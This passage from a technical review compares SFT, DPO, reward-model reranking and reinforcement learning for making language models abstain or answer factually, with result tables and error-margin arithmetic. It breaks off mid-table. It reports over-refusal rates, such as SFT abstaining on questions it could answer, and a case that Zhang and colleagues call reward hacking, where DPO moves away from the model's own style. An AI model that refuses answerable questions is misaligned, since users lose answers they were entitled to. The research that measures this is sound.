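For SFT, Cheng and colleagues trained the model on every training question and its target. They made ten passes over the data and kept the version that did best on the validation questions.

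DPO and reranking needed preference pairs, so the researchers split the training questions in half. They trained an SFT model on one half, sampled its replies to the other half, and built two kinds of pair:

- for a known question, a correct answer ranked above the abstention sentence
- for an unknown question, the abstention sentence ranked above a wrong answer

The half-data SFT model was the reference model for DPO, the starting point for the reward model, and the source of the ten candidate answers for reranking. Since the reward model came from the same Llama-2 weights, it had no extra pretraining. The project's code page, OpenMOSS's *Say-I-Dont-Know*, confirms that DPO and reranking used the same SFT model and preference pairs.

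With the DPO loss alone, the trained model sometimes failed to reproduce the abstention sentence accurately. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a small SFT term:

loss = DPO loss + α × SFT loss on the preferred answer

They set α to 0.01 and β to 0.1, and trained for one pass.

Reranking sampled its ten candidates at random, and the other methods used greedy decoding. As a baseline, the researchers instructed the original model to reply only "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

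### Results on TriviaQA

All figures are percentages of the 11,313 test questions.

| | Correct | Justified abstention | Truthful rate | Over-refusal or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 33.07 |
| SFT | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 25.25 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 22.11 |
| Best-of-10 | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 21.04 |

SFT raised the truthful rate by 7.8 points over prompting, but only by abstaining more, and its rate of correct answers was 8.8 points lower. DPO and reranking recovered that loss and still abstained on many more unknown questions than the prompted model.

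The last column combines two different failures, over-refusals and wrong answers. The SFT model over-refused on 19.24% of all questions and answered 6.00% wrongly. The original model had answered 45.05% of the questions correctly ten times out of ten, and the SFT model abstained on 43% of those. Reranking had an over-refusal rate of 11.53% and a hallucination rate of 9.51%. These two figures come from sample output on OpenMOSS's code page, under a file name that refers to SFT. The file name is almost certainly a mistake, because the rates of correct answers and justified abstentions in that output match the paper's best-of-10 results to two decimal places.

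The other figures allow an estimate of how DPO's 22.11% splits between hallucination and over-refusal. The unknown questions that the DPO model attempted made up 16.36% of the test set (54.95 − 38.59), compared with 8.76% for SFT and 14.36% for reranking. If the SFT and reranking models made few mistakes on known questions, their hallucination rates imply that they correctly answered about a third of the unknown questions they attempted. Applying the same success rate to DPO gives a hallucination rate of about 11% and an over-refusal rate of about 11%.

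DPO's result depends heavily on the SFT term. Without it, the truthful rate was 66.14%, slightly below prompting. Part of that drop may come from the grading, which counted an abstention as a wrong answer unless it used the fixed sentence. The pairs for known questions also directly lower the probability of the fixed sentence, because it is the rejected answer in those pairs. The 77.89% is the best result among the five values of α that Cheng and colleagues report. The other three non-zero values gave between 75.55% and 76.68%, which would cut DPO's lead over SFT from 3.1 points to between 0.8 and 1.9.

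The researchers also used the reward model for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that trains the answering model to earn higher rewards. PPO reached a truthful rate of 76.47%, between SFT and DPO. Using the reward model to pick among ten samples gave a better result than using it for further training.

### The penalty at which SFT overtakes DPO

The weighted score from the opening section (correct − λ × wrong) puts the methods in a different order from the truthful rate.

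| | Correct | Wrong | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 28.6 | 6.0 | 28.6 | 22.6 | 10.6 |
| DPO (wrong answers estimated) | 39.3 | 11 | 39.3 | 28 | 6 |
| Best-of-10 | 38.4 | 9.5 | 38.4 | 28.9 | 9.8 |

DPO gives 10.7 more correct answers per hundred questions than SFT but also about 5 more wrong ones, so SFT scores higher once λ exceeds about 2.1. That value corresponds to a user who wants an answer only if it is at least 68% likely to be right. The estimate depends on how many of DPO's failures were wrong answers, but the crossover can't be lower than 0.67, its value if all the failures (22.11%) were wrong answers.

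SFT overtakes reranking at λ = 2.79, which can be calculated without estimates. The crossover between DPO and reranking is around λ = 0.6. At λ = 9, all three methods score below zero, and a model that always abstained would beat them.

Based on this table, a quiz app developer would choose DPO, and a developer who needs answers to be at least 75% reliable would choose SFT. The SFT model has the lowest hallucination rate of the three, although it looked over-cautious on the truthful rate.

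### The order changes on Natural Questions

Cheng and colleagues then tested the models, without further training, on 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google search queries. These were much harder for Llama-2-7b-chat, and only 24.65% counted as known under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

| | Correct | Justified abstention | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 19.75 | 41.72 | 61.47 |
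| SFT | 15.93 | 53.99 | 69.92 |
| DPO | 20.91 | 45.60 | 66.51 |
| Best-of-10 | 20.55 | 47.40 | 67.95 |

SFT now came first of the three and DPO last. The researchers attribute this to preference training encouraging the model to answer more questions. DPO still gave 5 points more correct answers than SFT, but it lost 8.4 points of justified abstentions.

Some arithmetic suggests that the mix of questions was enough to change the order. If we again assume that the models made few mistakes on known TriviaQA questions, SFT gave a truthful reply to about 57% of known questions and 89% of unknown ones. The figures were about 74% and 83% for reranking, and about 75% and 80% for DPO. Applying the same rates to a test set with 24.65% known questions gives truthful rates of 81.3% for SFT, 80.7% for reranking and about 79% for DPO, which is the order on Natural Questions. By the same calculation, SFT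 overtakes DPO once about two-thirds of the questions are unknown, and overtakes reranking at about 73%.

The actual truthful rates were 11 to 13 points lower than the mix alone would give, because all three methods abstained less often on unknown questions outside TriviaQA. SFT's abstention rate on unknown questions fell from 84% on TriviaQA to 72% on Natural Questions, reranking's from 74% to 63%, and DPO's from 70% to 61%.

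A third test used 8,857 questions from ALCUNA, a benchmark about artificial entities that no model can know anything about. SFT, DPO and reranking performed about equally, each abstaining on about 98% of the questions, compared with 91.67% for prompting. Abstaining on questions about made-up entities was apparently much easier than recognising gaps in knowledge about real things.

### Labels that favour abstention

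The ten-out-of-ten rule often labels questions as unknown even though the model nearly always gets them right. If each sample has a 90% chance of being correct, all ten are correct with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. In the other 65% of cases, the question counts as unknown and the SFT target is an abstention. At a 95% success rate, the question counts as known 60% of the time, and even at 99% the label is wrong about one time in ten.

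If a group of questions all have a 90% success rate and the model can't tell them apart, an SFT model that learns its targets perfectly will give the abstention sentence a probability of 65% on each question, and greedy decoding will produce that sentence every time. The abstention sentence remains the majority target until the success rate reaches 93%. In the weighted score, that threshold corresponds to λ = 14, a much heavier penalty than any benchmark discussed so far uses.

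The truthful rate, the study's main score, is more lenient than the labels. On a question with a 90% success rate, answering earns credit 90% of the time, while abstaining earns it only when the label is "unknown", which is 65% of the time. The break-even point is a success rate of about 84%. Between 84% and 93%, an SFT model therefore loses points by abstaining, as it was trained to do. Some of what Cheng and colleagues call an alignment tax on SFT results from this labelling rule.

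The official over-refusal figures also leave out many of these cases, because abstaining on a question labelled "unknown" counts as justified even if the model would have got it right nine times in ten. The SFT model's true over-refusal rate was therefore probably above 19.24%.

The preference pairs are less biased towards abstention than the SFT targets, even though both come from the same labels. On the award question, for example, the model gives the correct name, Sugeno, three times in ten. SFT raises the probability of the abstention sentence and lowers the probability of other answers, including Sugeno. The DPO pair ranks the abstention sentence above one of the wrong names and doesn't include Sugeno. No pair in the set ranks an abstention above a correct answer. An unknown question also yields a pair only if the half-data SFT model answered it incorrectly, which will happen less often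 on questions it usually gets right. These omissions may partly explain why DPO and reranking answered more questions, and building the pairs differently could remove that advantage.

### Moving the threshold

Cheng and colleagues repeated SFT with ten thresholds, from one correct sample in ten to all ten. As the threshold rose, more training questions had abstention targets, and the trained model gave fewer correct answers and more justified abstentions. The truthful rate also rose, which the researchers took as a sign that a strict threshold helps the model distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't.

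However, changing the threshold also changes the measure. A stricter threshold makes more test questions count as unknown, so more abstentions count as justified. A model that always abstained would have a truthful rate of 54.95% at the strictest setting and a lower rate at every other setting. To test whether strict labels improve a model's judgement, researchers would need to keep the test labels fixed while changing the training labels. The effect of the SFT term on DPO also depends on the threshold. At 0.5, adding the term with α = 0.01 lowered DPO's truthful rate from 74.28% to 72.39%, whereas at 1.0 it raised the rate.

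Hindsight instruction relabelling is a form of SFT that lets users adjust the threshold after training. It combines the data sets from all ten thresholds with one that consists entirely of abstentions, and puts a confidence level from 0 to 1 before each question. The model learns to abstain more at lower levels. Its truthful rate was 75.91% on TriviaQA and 72.30% on Natural Questions, the harder test set, where SFT with this better data beat every other method in the study.

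Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, object to dividing questions into only two groups, known and unknown. They add a middle group, which the model answers correctly some of the time, and train the model to answer these questions rather than abstain. They also add a loss that pulls the model's internal representations towards those of good replies and away from those of bad ones. On TriviaQA, Llama-2-7b-chat trained this way reached a truthful rate of 78.2% with 37.3% correct answers, against 73.2% and 28.0% for their own SFT baseline. When they applied the added loss to one group at a time, the middle group produced the most correct answers, 36.5%, compared with 28.7% for the known group and 30.0% for the unknown group. This fits the view that much of SFT's loss of correct answers comes from how it treats questions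 the model half knows. The method's overall result is also close to those of DPO and best-of-10, although it uses neither preference optimisation nor a reward model.

Cheng and colleagues also found that labels from another model's answers lowered SFT's truthful rate and that larger Llama-2 models raised it.

### No pair compares a correct answer with a wrong one

Neither kind of pair contains both a correct and a wrong answer to the same question. This gap in the design matters most for reranking.

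A reward model could therefore fit all of these pairs by predicting from the question alone whether the language model is likely to know the answer. That prediction would not help it choose between two names. The pairs contain indirect evidence about correctness, since correct answers are always preferred and wrong ones always rejected, but training does not require the reward model to use it.

The results are consistent with a scorer of this limited kind. The reranker was right on 80.1% of the questions it attempted, slightly below SFT's 82.6%. However, it attempted 48% of the test set and the SFT model only 35%, and the extra questions were presumably harder. On the extra 13%, the net success rate was about 74%, so the reranker was good at finding answerable questions on which the SFT model had abstained. The reported rates don't show whether it ever picked the right name from a batch of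 conflicting ones.

Li and colleagues point out one practical reason for the gap, which is that with a threshold of 1.0, the original model has no wrong answers to its known questions that could serve as the rejected answer in such a pair. Unknown questions could have supplied the missing pairs, since many will have had both correct and wrong samples.

### Different SFT data and ten times the samples

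DPO and reranking are easy to compare because they share an SFT model and a set of preference pairs, but comparing either with SFT is harder. The model in the SFT row was trained on targets for all the training questions, while DPO and reranking started from one trained on only half of them. The main results don't include that half-data model. If it abstained less than the full SFT model, some of the gain in correct answers came from the smaller data set, not the preference pairs.

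The methods also differ in decoding. Reranking samples its candidates, so it can recover answers where greedy decoding would give only a fixed abstention sentence, as in the birthday example. Comparing reranking with a single random sample from the same model, or with a majority vote among the same ten samples, would have helped isolate the reward model's contribution.

The majority vote would also have been a fairer comparison in terms of compute. Best-of-10 generated about 113,000 replies to the 11,313 TriviaQA questions, all of which the reward model then had to score. Reranking beat DPO by 1.07 points on TriviaQA and 1.44 on Natural Questions, a small gain for ten times the generation. A developer who already has a reward model might still accept the extra compute for questions where errors have serious consequences.

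### Sampling error and training runs

The standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n the number of questions. With 11,313 questions and truthful rates near 78%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.8 points for one method and 1.1 points for the difference between two. With 3,610 questions and rates near 68%, the margins are about 1.5 and 2.1 points.

| Difference in truthful rate | Points | 95% margin |
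|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: DPO over SFT | 3.14 | 1.1 |
| TriviaQA: best-of-10 over DPO | 1.07 | 1.1 |
| Natural Questions: SFT over DPO | 3.41 | 2.1 |
| Natural Questions: SFT over best-of-10 | 1.97 | 2.1 |
| Natural Questions: best-of-10 over DPO | 1.44 | 2.2 |

DPO's lead over SFT on TriviaQA and SFT's lead over DPO on Natural Questions are both too large to attribute to chance in which questions were sampled. The other three differences are not clearly distinguishable from zero. The margins of error assume that each method answered a separate set of questions. Because the methods answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison would probably give narrower margins, and reranking's small lead over DPO on TriviaQA might then be clearly distinguishable from zero.

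Differences between training runs look like a bigger problem. Li and colleagues trained their SFT baseline from the same model as the earlier study and used the same test sets, but they made two passes over the data instead of ten and used a lower learning rate. Their figures for prompting, 66.9% and 61.1%, nearly match the earlier 66.93% and 61.47%, so the test labels were probably the same. Their SFT model had a truthful rate of 73.2% on TriviaQA and 60.3% on Natural Questions, which are 1.5 and 9.6 points below the earlier results. On Natural Questions, it answered 32.8% of questions correctly and justifiably abstained on 27.5%, compared with 15.93% and 53.99% for the earlier model.

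A change of that size is nearly three times the largest gap between the three methods on Natural Questions. Using the later SFT figure would drop SFT from first to last and remove the apparent reversal. Cheng and colleagues report one result per method, so their tables don't show how much DPO or reranking results would vary with retraining. The paper gives an SFT learning rate of 0.0001, but the OpenMOSS code uses 0.00002, so anyone repeating the training must choose between them. The sample reranking command on the same OpenMOSS page draws its ten candidates from the original chat model, which almost never abstains. Those candidates could not produce the published 52% abstention rate, so the paper's results must have come from a different command.

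### A repeat with questions about images

*Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar design to LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. They again sampled ten answers per question, but counted a question as known if at least seven were correct. They used the same two kinds of pairs. They compared SFT with DPO and two related methods, but did not test reranking. The test set had 3,000 questions, 60% of them known.

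| Truthful rate | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7B model, no instruction to abstain | 67.1 | 57.4 |
| 13B model, no instruction to abstain | 73.5 | 56.9 |
| 7B model, instruction and two examples | 64.4 | 63.1 |
| 13B model, instruction and two examples | 67.3 | 71.1 |

Without an instruction, SFT was well ahead, even though most questions were known and DPO had done better on known questions in TriviaQA. The 7B DPO model hardly abstained. Justified abstentions made up 5.5% of its replies, compared with 32.7% for SFT, while correct answers made up 51.9%, compared with 34.4%. DPO had started from an SFT model, so preference training seems to have undone most of the abstention that SFT had taught. Song and colleagues used the plain DPO loss, without the small SFT term that made DPO work in the earlier study. ORPO, another method they tested, combines an SFT loss with a preference term. It did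 better than DPO in all four settings, reaching 76.6% on the 13B model with instructions.

The instruction and examples narrowed the gap on the 7B model to 1.3 points, which is within sampling error, and put DPO ahead on the 13B model. They also raised the untrained 13B model to 69.4%, above the SFT version's 67.3%.

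## Other controlled comparisons on small models

Cheng and colleagues trained on pairs of an answer and an abstention, but never on pairs of a correct answer and a wrong one. Later studies used those missing pairs or changed the questions, the source of the training answers or the scoring. They again held the model fixed while varying the method, but most measured only how often the model was right.

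### Pairs of correct and wrong answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Memory Alignment*, used GPT-4 to generate about 181,000 short Chinese questions from an online encyclopedia. They sampled eight answers per training question from each of two chat models, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Baichuan1-Chat. For DPO they paired a model's correct answers with its wrong ones, and for SFT they used one of its correct answers as the target. They also trained on GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 graded the replies to 3,462 test questions and marked "I don't know" as wrong. Such replies were only about 1% of the total, so the study provides almost no evidence about abstention.

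| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2 | Baichuan1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.3 | 48.2 |
| SFT on the model's own answers | 55.4 | 51.3 |
| DPO on the model's own answers | 58.8 | 58.3 |
| SFT on GPT-4's answers | 50.4 | 55.9 |
| DPO, GPT-4's correct answers over GPT-4's wrong ones | 55.8 | 49.1 |
| DPO, GPT-4's correct answers over the model's wrong ones | not tested | 5.4 |

With self-generated data, DPO beat SFT by 3.4 points on Qwen2 and 7.0 on Baichuan1, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. Having more training data does not explain DPO's lead. When Zhang and colleagues cut Baichuan1's DPO training to 24,000 questions, less data than the SFT run had, DPO still reached 57.4% accuracy. Giving SFT every correct sample instead of one raised its accuracy only to 52.4%. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss lowered accuracy slightly, to 57.2%, whereas Cheng and colleagues needed such a term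 to make DPO work, possibly because their model had to reproduce one fixed abstention sentence.

The source of the answers mattered more than the method. Baichuan1's accuracy after DPO ranged from 5.4% to 58.3%. It fell to 5.4% when GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers and Baichuan1 wrote the rejected ones. A model can satisfy the DPO loss on such pairs by moving away from its own writing style, regardless of which answer is factually correct. Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking and recommend taking both answers from the same source.

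That advice was not enough for GPT-4's own pairs, which hardly changed the accuracy of either model. Many of these pairs probably differed in a single detail, as in the paper's example, where the correct answer dates the first microwave quantum amplifier to 1954 and a wrong one repeats the sentence with 1958. Near-identical pairs like these are risky according to Razin and colleagues' theory. Using another model's answers can't be the whole problem, because Qwen2 reached 58.2% with DPO on pairs sampled from Baichuan.

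### A disagreement over DPO and SFT

The ranking was different in English. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning. They removed test questions that asked about a fact in the training data, so a model could not gain by memorising answers.

Besides SFT and DPO, they tested two methods that keep sampling from the model as it trains. Rejection fine-tuning samples answers from the latest version of the model, uses the correct ones as SFT targets, and repeats. Their reinforcement learning method samples a group of answers to each question and makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. These are the average accuracies (%) over the three models:

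| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 57.3 | 26.2 | 25.8 | 4.4 |
| DPO | 57.5 | 25.5 | 21.2 | 4.4 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 59.5 | 29.7 | 24.9 | 4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 | 4.3 |

No method helped on SimpleQA, where the models almost never answered correctly to begin with. On the other three test sets, SFT beat DPO in six of the nine combinations of model and test, and rejection fine-tuning (SFT on self-generated data) beat DPO in all nine.

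Zhang and colleagues found the reverse, and neither paper establishes why the results differ. One possible reason is that rejection fine-tuning refreshes its samples during training, while Zhang and colleagues sampled their SFT targets once. The amount of data may also matter. Yang and colleagues used at most 10,000 training questions from each of TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and Zhang and colleagues found that DPO's benefit kept growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of questions.

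Another possible reason is that DPO pairs are hard to build for the most useful training questions. Yang and colleagues drew 128 samples per training question before reinforcement learning and found no correct answer for about 18% of the questions. Training on only those questions still recovered 83% of the full gain, because the model occasionally produced correct answers during training and reinforcement learning reinforced them. A developer who samples DPO pairs in advance would usually have no correct answer to prefer on such questions.

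The reinforcement learning reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which is the weighted score with λ = 0. Kalai and colleagues argue that abstaining never improves a model's score under this kind of grading. Yang and colleagues report neither abstention nor hallucination rates, so the added correct answers may have come with extra false ones. The gain also depended on how answers were graded during training. Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30% to 46% when a large language model graded the answers, but only to 32% when the reward required an exact text match.

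### Correct answers already among the samples

Yang and colleagues did not test a reward model as a reranker, but their results suggest how much one could help. On Natural Questions, the original models needed 16 or 32 samples to include a correct answer as often as the reinforcement-learning models did in one or two. With 256 samples, the two were nearly level. Most of the correct answers that training brought out were therefore already among the original models' samples, and a reranker could have selected them if it could recognise them.

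Majority voting over 32 samples gave only marginal gains. It fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong, which is also when a good reward model would be most useful.

Reinforcement learning fixed about 52% of the questions that the original models got wrong but answered correctly in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples. If we treat those counts as the success rate of a single sample, ten samples would contain a correct answer for between 52% and 74% of such questions. Best-of-10 reranking would need a nearly perfect scorer to match reinforcement learning at the lower end of that range. Reranking would have little chance of fixing questions with no correct answer in 128 samples, while reinforcement learning fixed 6% to 13% of them.

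Zhang and colleagues found the same potential in Baichuan1. In every subject they covered, at least one of eight varied samples was correct far more often than a single ordinary reply was. They used the samples to build training pairs but did not try reranking them.

### When the preferred answer is false

In both of those studies, the researchers knew which answers were correct. General preference data are less reliable, because judges may prefer a fluent but false answer to a true one that is plainly written. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) modified DPO to deal with this in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They took a public collection of preference pairs, had GPT-4o-mini label each reply as factual or hallucinated, and added replies with deliberately inserted errors. The final set had 45,000 pairs.

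Their method, F-DPO, makes two changes. If the preferred reply is false and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them. It then demands a wider margin wherever a factual reply is paired with a false one:

F-DPO loss = log(1 + e^(−β(m − c × d)))

Here m is the usual DPO margin, d is 1 when a factual reply is paired with a false one and 0 otherwise, and c is a constant, set to 100 in the main experiments. When d is 0, the formula is ordinary DPO.

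The constant c keeps a pair influential for longer. In ordinary DPO, a pair's influence on the model is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(βm)). With β = 0.1, this influence is 50% of its maximum at the start and about 5% once the margin reaches 29. With c = 100, it is almost 100% at the start and still 99.9% at a margin of 29. Training therefore continues to separate true replies from false ones long after ordinary DPO would be learning mainly from other pairs.

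Chaduvula and colleagues compared the methods on 500 TruthfulQA questions, using Qwen2.5-14B. MC1 is the multiple-choice version with one correct option, and MC2 is the version with several. The last column shows how much the model's written answer overlaps with a truthful reference answer.

| | MC1 (%) | MC2 (%) | Text overlap (ROUGE-L, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0 | 35.7 | 31.5 |
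| SFT | 37.1 | 28.6 | 36.3 |
| SFT on factual replies only | 39.3 | 29.6 | 38.3 |
| DPO | 47.2 | 36.2 | 31.8 |
| F-DPO | 58.5 | 53.1 | 30.6 |

SFT did worst on multiple choice and best on overlap, and F-DPO did the opposite. Multiple choice suits preference training because both depend on whether the model assigns a higher probability to a true statement than to a false one. SFT has no term that lowers the probability of the false statement. Overlap rewards wording that resembles the reference, which is closer to what SFT trains the model to produce. None of the three columns measures abstention.

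Chaduvula and colleagues attribute DPO's drop below the original model to false replies among the preferred answers it was trained on. The TruthfulQA result is weak support for this explanation. The 2.8-point drop on MC1 is well within the margin of error of about 6 points for 500 questions, and DPO scored slightly higher than the original model on MC2.

Their own test set provides better support. They defined the hallucination rate as the share of replies that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10. Plain DPO raised that rate on five of seven models. The researchers retrained four of those five with the swapped labels and no other change. Three then hallucinated less than they had before DPO, and the fourth ended within 0.2 percentage points of its original rate. On Qwen2-7B, for example, the rate was 18.2% originally, 23.8% after plain DPO and 17.6% after DPO with swapped labels.

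The full F-DPO method lowered the rate on six of the seven models. On Gemma-2-2B, the rate rose from 9.8% before training to 11.6% after. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so any systematic mistakes it makes would favour F-DPO. However, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.8 on a sample of replies.

### The one study that counted abstentions

The vision-language experiment by Song and colleagues is the only one in this group that gives credit for abstaining. On their main test, SFT beat DPO by a wide margin when the prompt did not include an instruction to abstain. ORPO, which combines an SFT loss with a preference term, also trailed SFT there, with truthful rates of 60.0% against 67.1% on the 7B model and 66.2% against 73.5% on the 13B model. The paper's text nevertheless describes ORPO's 60.0% as the leading score. With an instruction and two examples,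 ORPO beat SFT on both models, by 2.1 and 9.3 points.

Song and colleagues then tested the 7B models, without further training, on school science questions from the ScienceQA dataset. Half of the questions were known and half unknown, and the prompt again included the instruction and examples.

| ScienceQA (%) | Correct | Justified abstention | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 30.3 | 25.8 | 56.1 |
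| SFT | 24.0 | 35.5 | 59.5 |
| DPO | 33.9 | 26.2 | 60.1 |
| ORPO | 28.1 | 35.7 | 63.8 |

SFT and DPO had almost the same truthful rate, but DPO's share of correct answers was 9.9 percentage points higher and SFT's share of justified abstentions was 9.3 points higher, both measured over all questions. ORPO justifiably abstained as often as SFT and answered more questions correctly.

On blurred or obscured photographs, where abstaining was the only right response, SFT abstained 95.6% of the time, the prompted model 84.3% and DPO 82.8%. A model that abstained on every question would score 100% on this test, so SFT's higher score may only mean that it abstains more often in general.

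### Reranking by a reward model

Only one of these studies tested SFT, DPO and reward-model reranking together. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) used Meta's first-generation LLaMA-7B. DPO started from an SFT model, which also generated the 16 candidates for reranking. The factuality score is the share of replies that a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged at least as good as a reference answer. For summaries, a separate classifier checked whether the source text supported the claims. The workshop paper and its 2025 preprint describe the same experiment, so they count as one piece of evidence.

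With sampling at temperature 1.0, a setting that produces varied answers, the scores were:

| Factuality score (%) | SFT | Best-of-16 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (same source as the training data) | 74.0 | 75.6 | 76.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 60.5 | 62.6 | 66.2 |
| Sequential Instructions | 75.8 | 82.9 | 85.0 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 75.8 or 80.7 | 88.3 | 81.2 |

The paper's tables give different scores for SFT on summaries. On the other three sets, both DPO and reranking scored above SFT, with the clearest gains on Sequential Instructions. The differences between DPO and reranking on those sets are within the margin of error. At temperature 0.1, where the 16 candidates are similar, reranking was less than a point ahead of DPO on the first two sets and behind it on the other two.

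Reranking clearly outperformed DPO on summaries at temperature 1.0, but the reward model seems to have favoured long summaries. The share of summaries judged at least as concise as the reference fell from 53% with SFT to 12% with reranking.

These scores are a loose measure of factual accuracy. The study's definition of factuality includes completeness, so a longer reply can score higher by covering more, and DPO's replies were longer than SFT's. The judge agreed with human annotators on factuality 77.6% of the time. DPO and the reward model were also trained on safety data that was not used for SFT. Janiak and colleagues counted safety refusals but did not measure abstention.

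Student course projects have also combined SFT, DPO and reranking on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and report win rates above 90%. This is weak evidence about accuracy, because the same reward model was used to choose the answers and to decide which answer won. If a reranker picks the best of four samples and competes against a fifth sample from the same model, the highest of the five scores belongs to one of the four 80% of the time. The reranker therefore wins 80% of comparisons even if the reward model's scores are unrelated to factual accuracy. These projects did not measure abstention either.

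Controlled comparisons rarely include reranking by a reward model. Apart from Cheng and colleagues, only Janiak and colleagues compared it with both SFT and DPO, and they used general instructions instead of factual questions with known answers.

| Study | Methods compared | Test | Better result | Abstention counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | DPO and SFT, self-generated data | Chinese factual questions, two models | DPO on both | No, marked as wrong |
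| Yang and colleagues | DPO and SFT | TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, three models | SFT in 6 of 9 cases | No |
| Yang and colleagues | DPO and rejection fine-tuning | Same | Rejection fine-tuning in 9 of 9 | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning and majority voting | Same | Reinforcement learning in 9 of 9 | No |
| Chaduvula and colleagues | DPO and SFT | TruthfulQA multiple choice | DPO | No |
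| Chaduvula and colleagues | F-DPO and DPO | TruthfulQA multiple choice | F-DPO | No |
| Song and colleagues | DPO and SFT | Questions about images, no instruction to abstain | SFT on both models | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | DPO and SFT | Same, with instruction and examples | No clear difference at 7B, DPO at 13B | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | ORPO and DPO | Both settings | ORPO | Yes |
| Janiak and colleagues | DPO and SFT | General instructions | DPO | Safety refusals only |
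| Janiak and colleagues | Best-of-16 and SFT | General instructions | Best-of-16 | Safety refusals only |
| Janiak and colleagues | Best-of-16 and DPO | General instructions | No clear difference | Safety refusals only |

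## Experiments that change the training data or the reward instead of the method

Zhang and colleagues' DPO results showed that the source of the training answers can matter more than the method. A study that trains SFT on one set of answers and DPO on another may therefore be measuring the effect of the answers instead of the method. Several groups have kept the method fixed and changed the training answers or the credit for abstaining. Most worked with SFT or reinforcement learning. Some added DPO as a baseline, but none tested reward-model reranking.

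### The default answer to an unfamiliar question

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, asked how a fine-tuned model responds to questions outside its knowledge. As in the birthday example, a model that can't predict the unfamiliar targets in its training data learns one blind guess that fits them as a group. They hypothesized that the model then gives that guess whenever a test question is unfamiliar.

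In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama-2-7B on different training sets for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. In the first set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, half were B and half were C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. On unfamiliar ones, the first model's probabilities became nearly even across the four letters, and the second model's split between B and C.

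For TriviaQA, they judged familiarity by sampling 12 answers from the original model, and built three training sets:

- every question had its true answer as the target
- unfamiliar questions had "I don't know" as the target
- the same number of "I don't know" targets went to questions chosen at random

The model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more as the test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were placed at random in the training data, the model abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The placement of these answers alone therefore taught the model when to abstain.

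This helps explain why Cheng and colleagues got a lower truthful rate from SFT when the known and unknown labels came from another model's answers. Such labels are partly random with respect to what the trained model knows. If two models each know half of the questions and their knowledge is unrelated, half of the abstention targets will be for questions the trained model could have answered. Real models share much of their knowledge, so the actual share should be smaller.

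### Training on answers written with retrieved documents

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that training a model on more accurate answers can make it less accurate. In a pilot study, they trained Llama-2-7B to write short biographies, using 500 people for training and 183 for testing. Some training biographies came from the model itself and some from the same model with access to retrieved documents. They scored the results with FActScore, which splits a text into separate claims and gives the percentage that a reference source supports.

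| Llama-2-7B | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Before training, with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-backed biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, its own better biographies over its own worse ones | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
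| DPO, retrieval-backed biographies over its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Changing the source of the training biographies changed SFT's score by 2.2 points and DPO's by 18.1. DPO beat SFT with self-generated data but did far worse with retrieval-backed data. Only DPO on self-generated pairs improved on the untrained model. SFT on self-generated biographies did slightly worse than the untrained model, although with 183 test biographies a gap of a point or two could be chance.

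Lin and colleagues attribute the damage to facts the model did not know. In Kang and colleagues' terms, a retrieval-backed biography of an obscure person teaches the model to fill in details for obscure people. The DPO result has a second possible cause, which Zhang and colleagues encountered when GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. The model could lower the loss just by moving away from its own style. The pilot can't separate these causes. The successful DPO run also used outside knowledge, since FActScore ranked the biographies, but only to choose between texts the model had written.

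In the main experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 on general instructions. They compared human-written targets with a mixture that used the model's own answers wherever an instruction called for facts. They also gave DPO two kinds of preferences, one for following instructions well and one for factual accuracy. The last column below shows correct claims minus false claims, the weighted score at λ = 1 applied to claims.

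| Llama-2-70B, biographies | Correct claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
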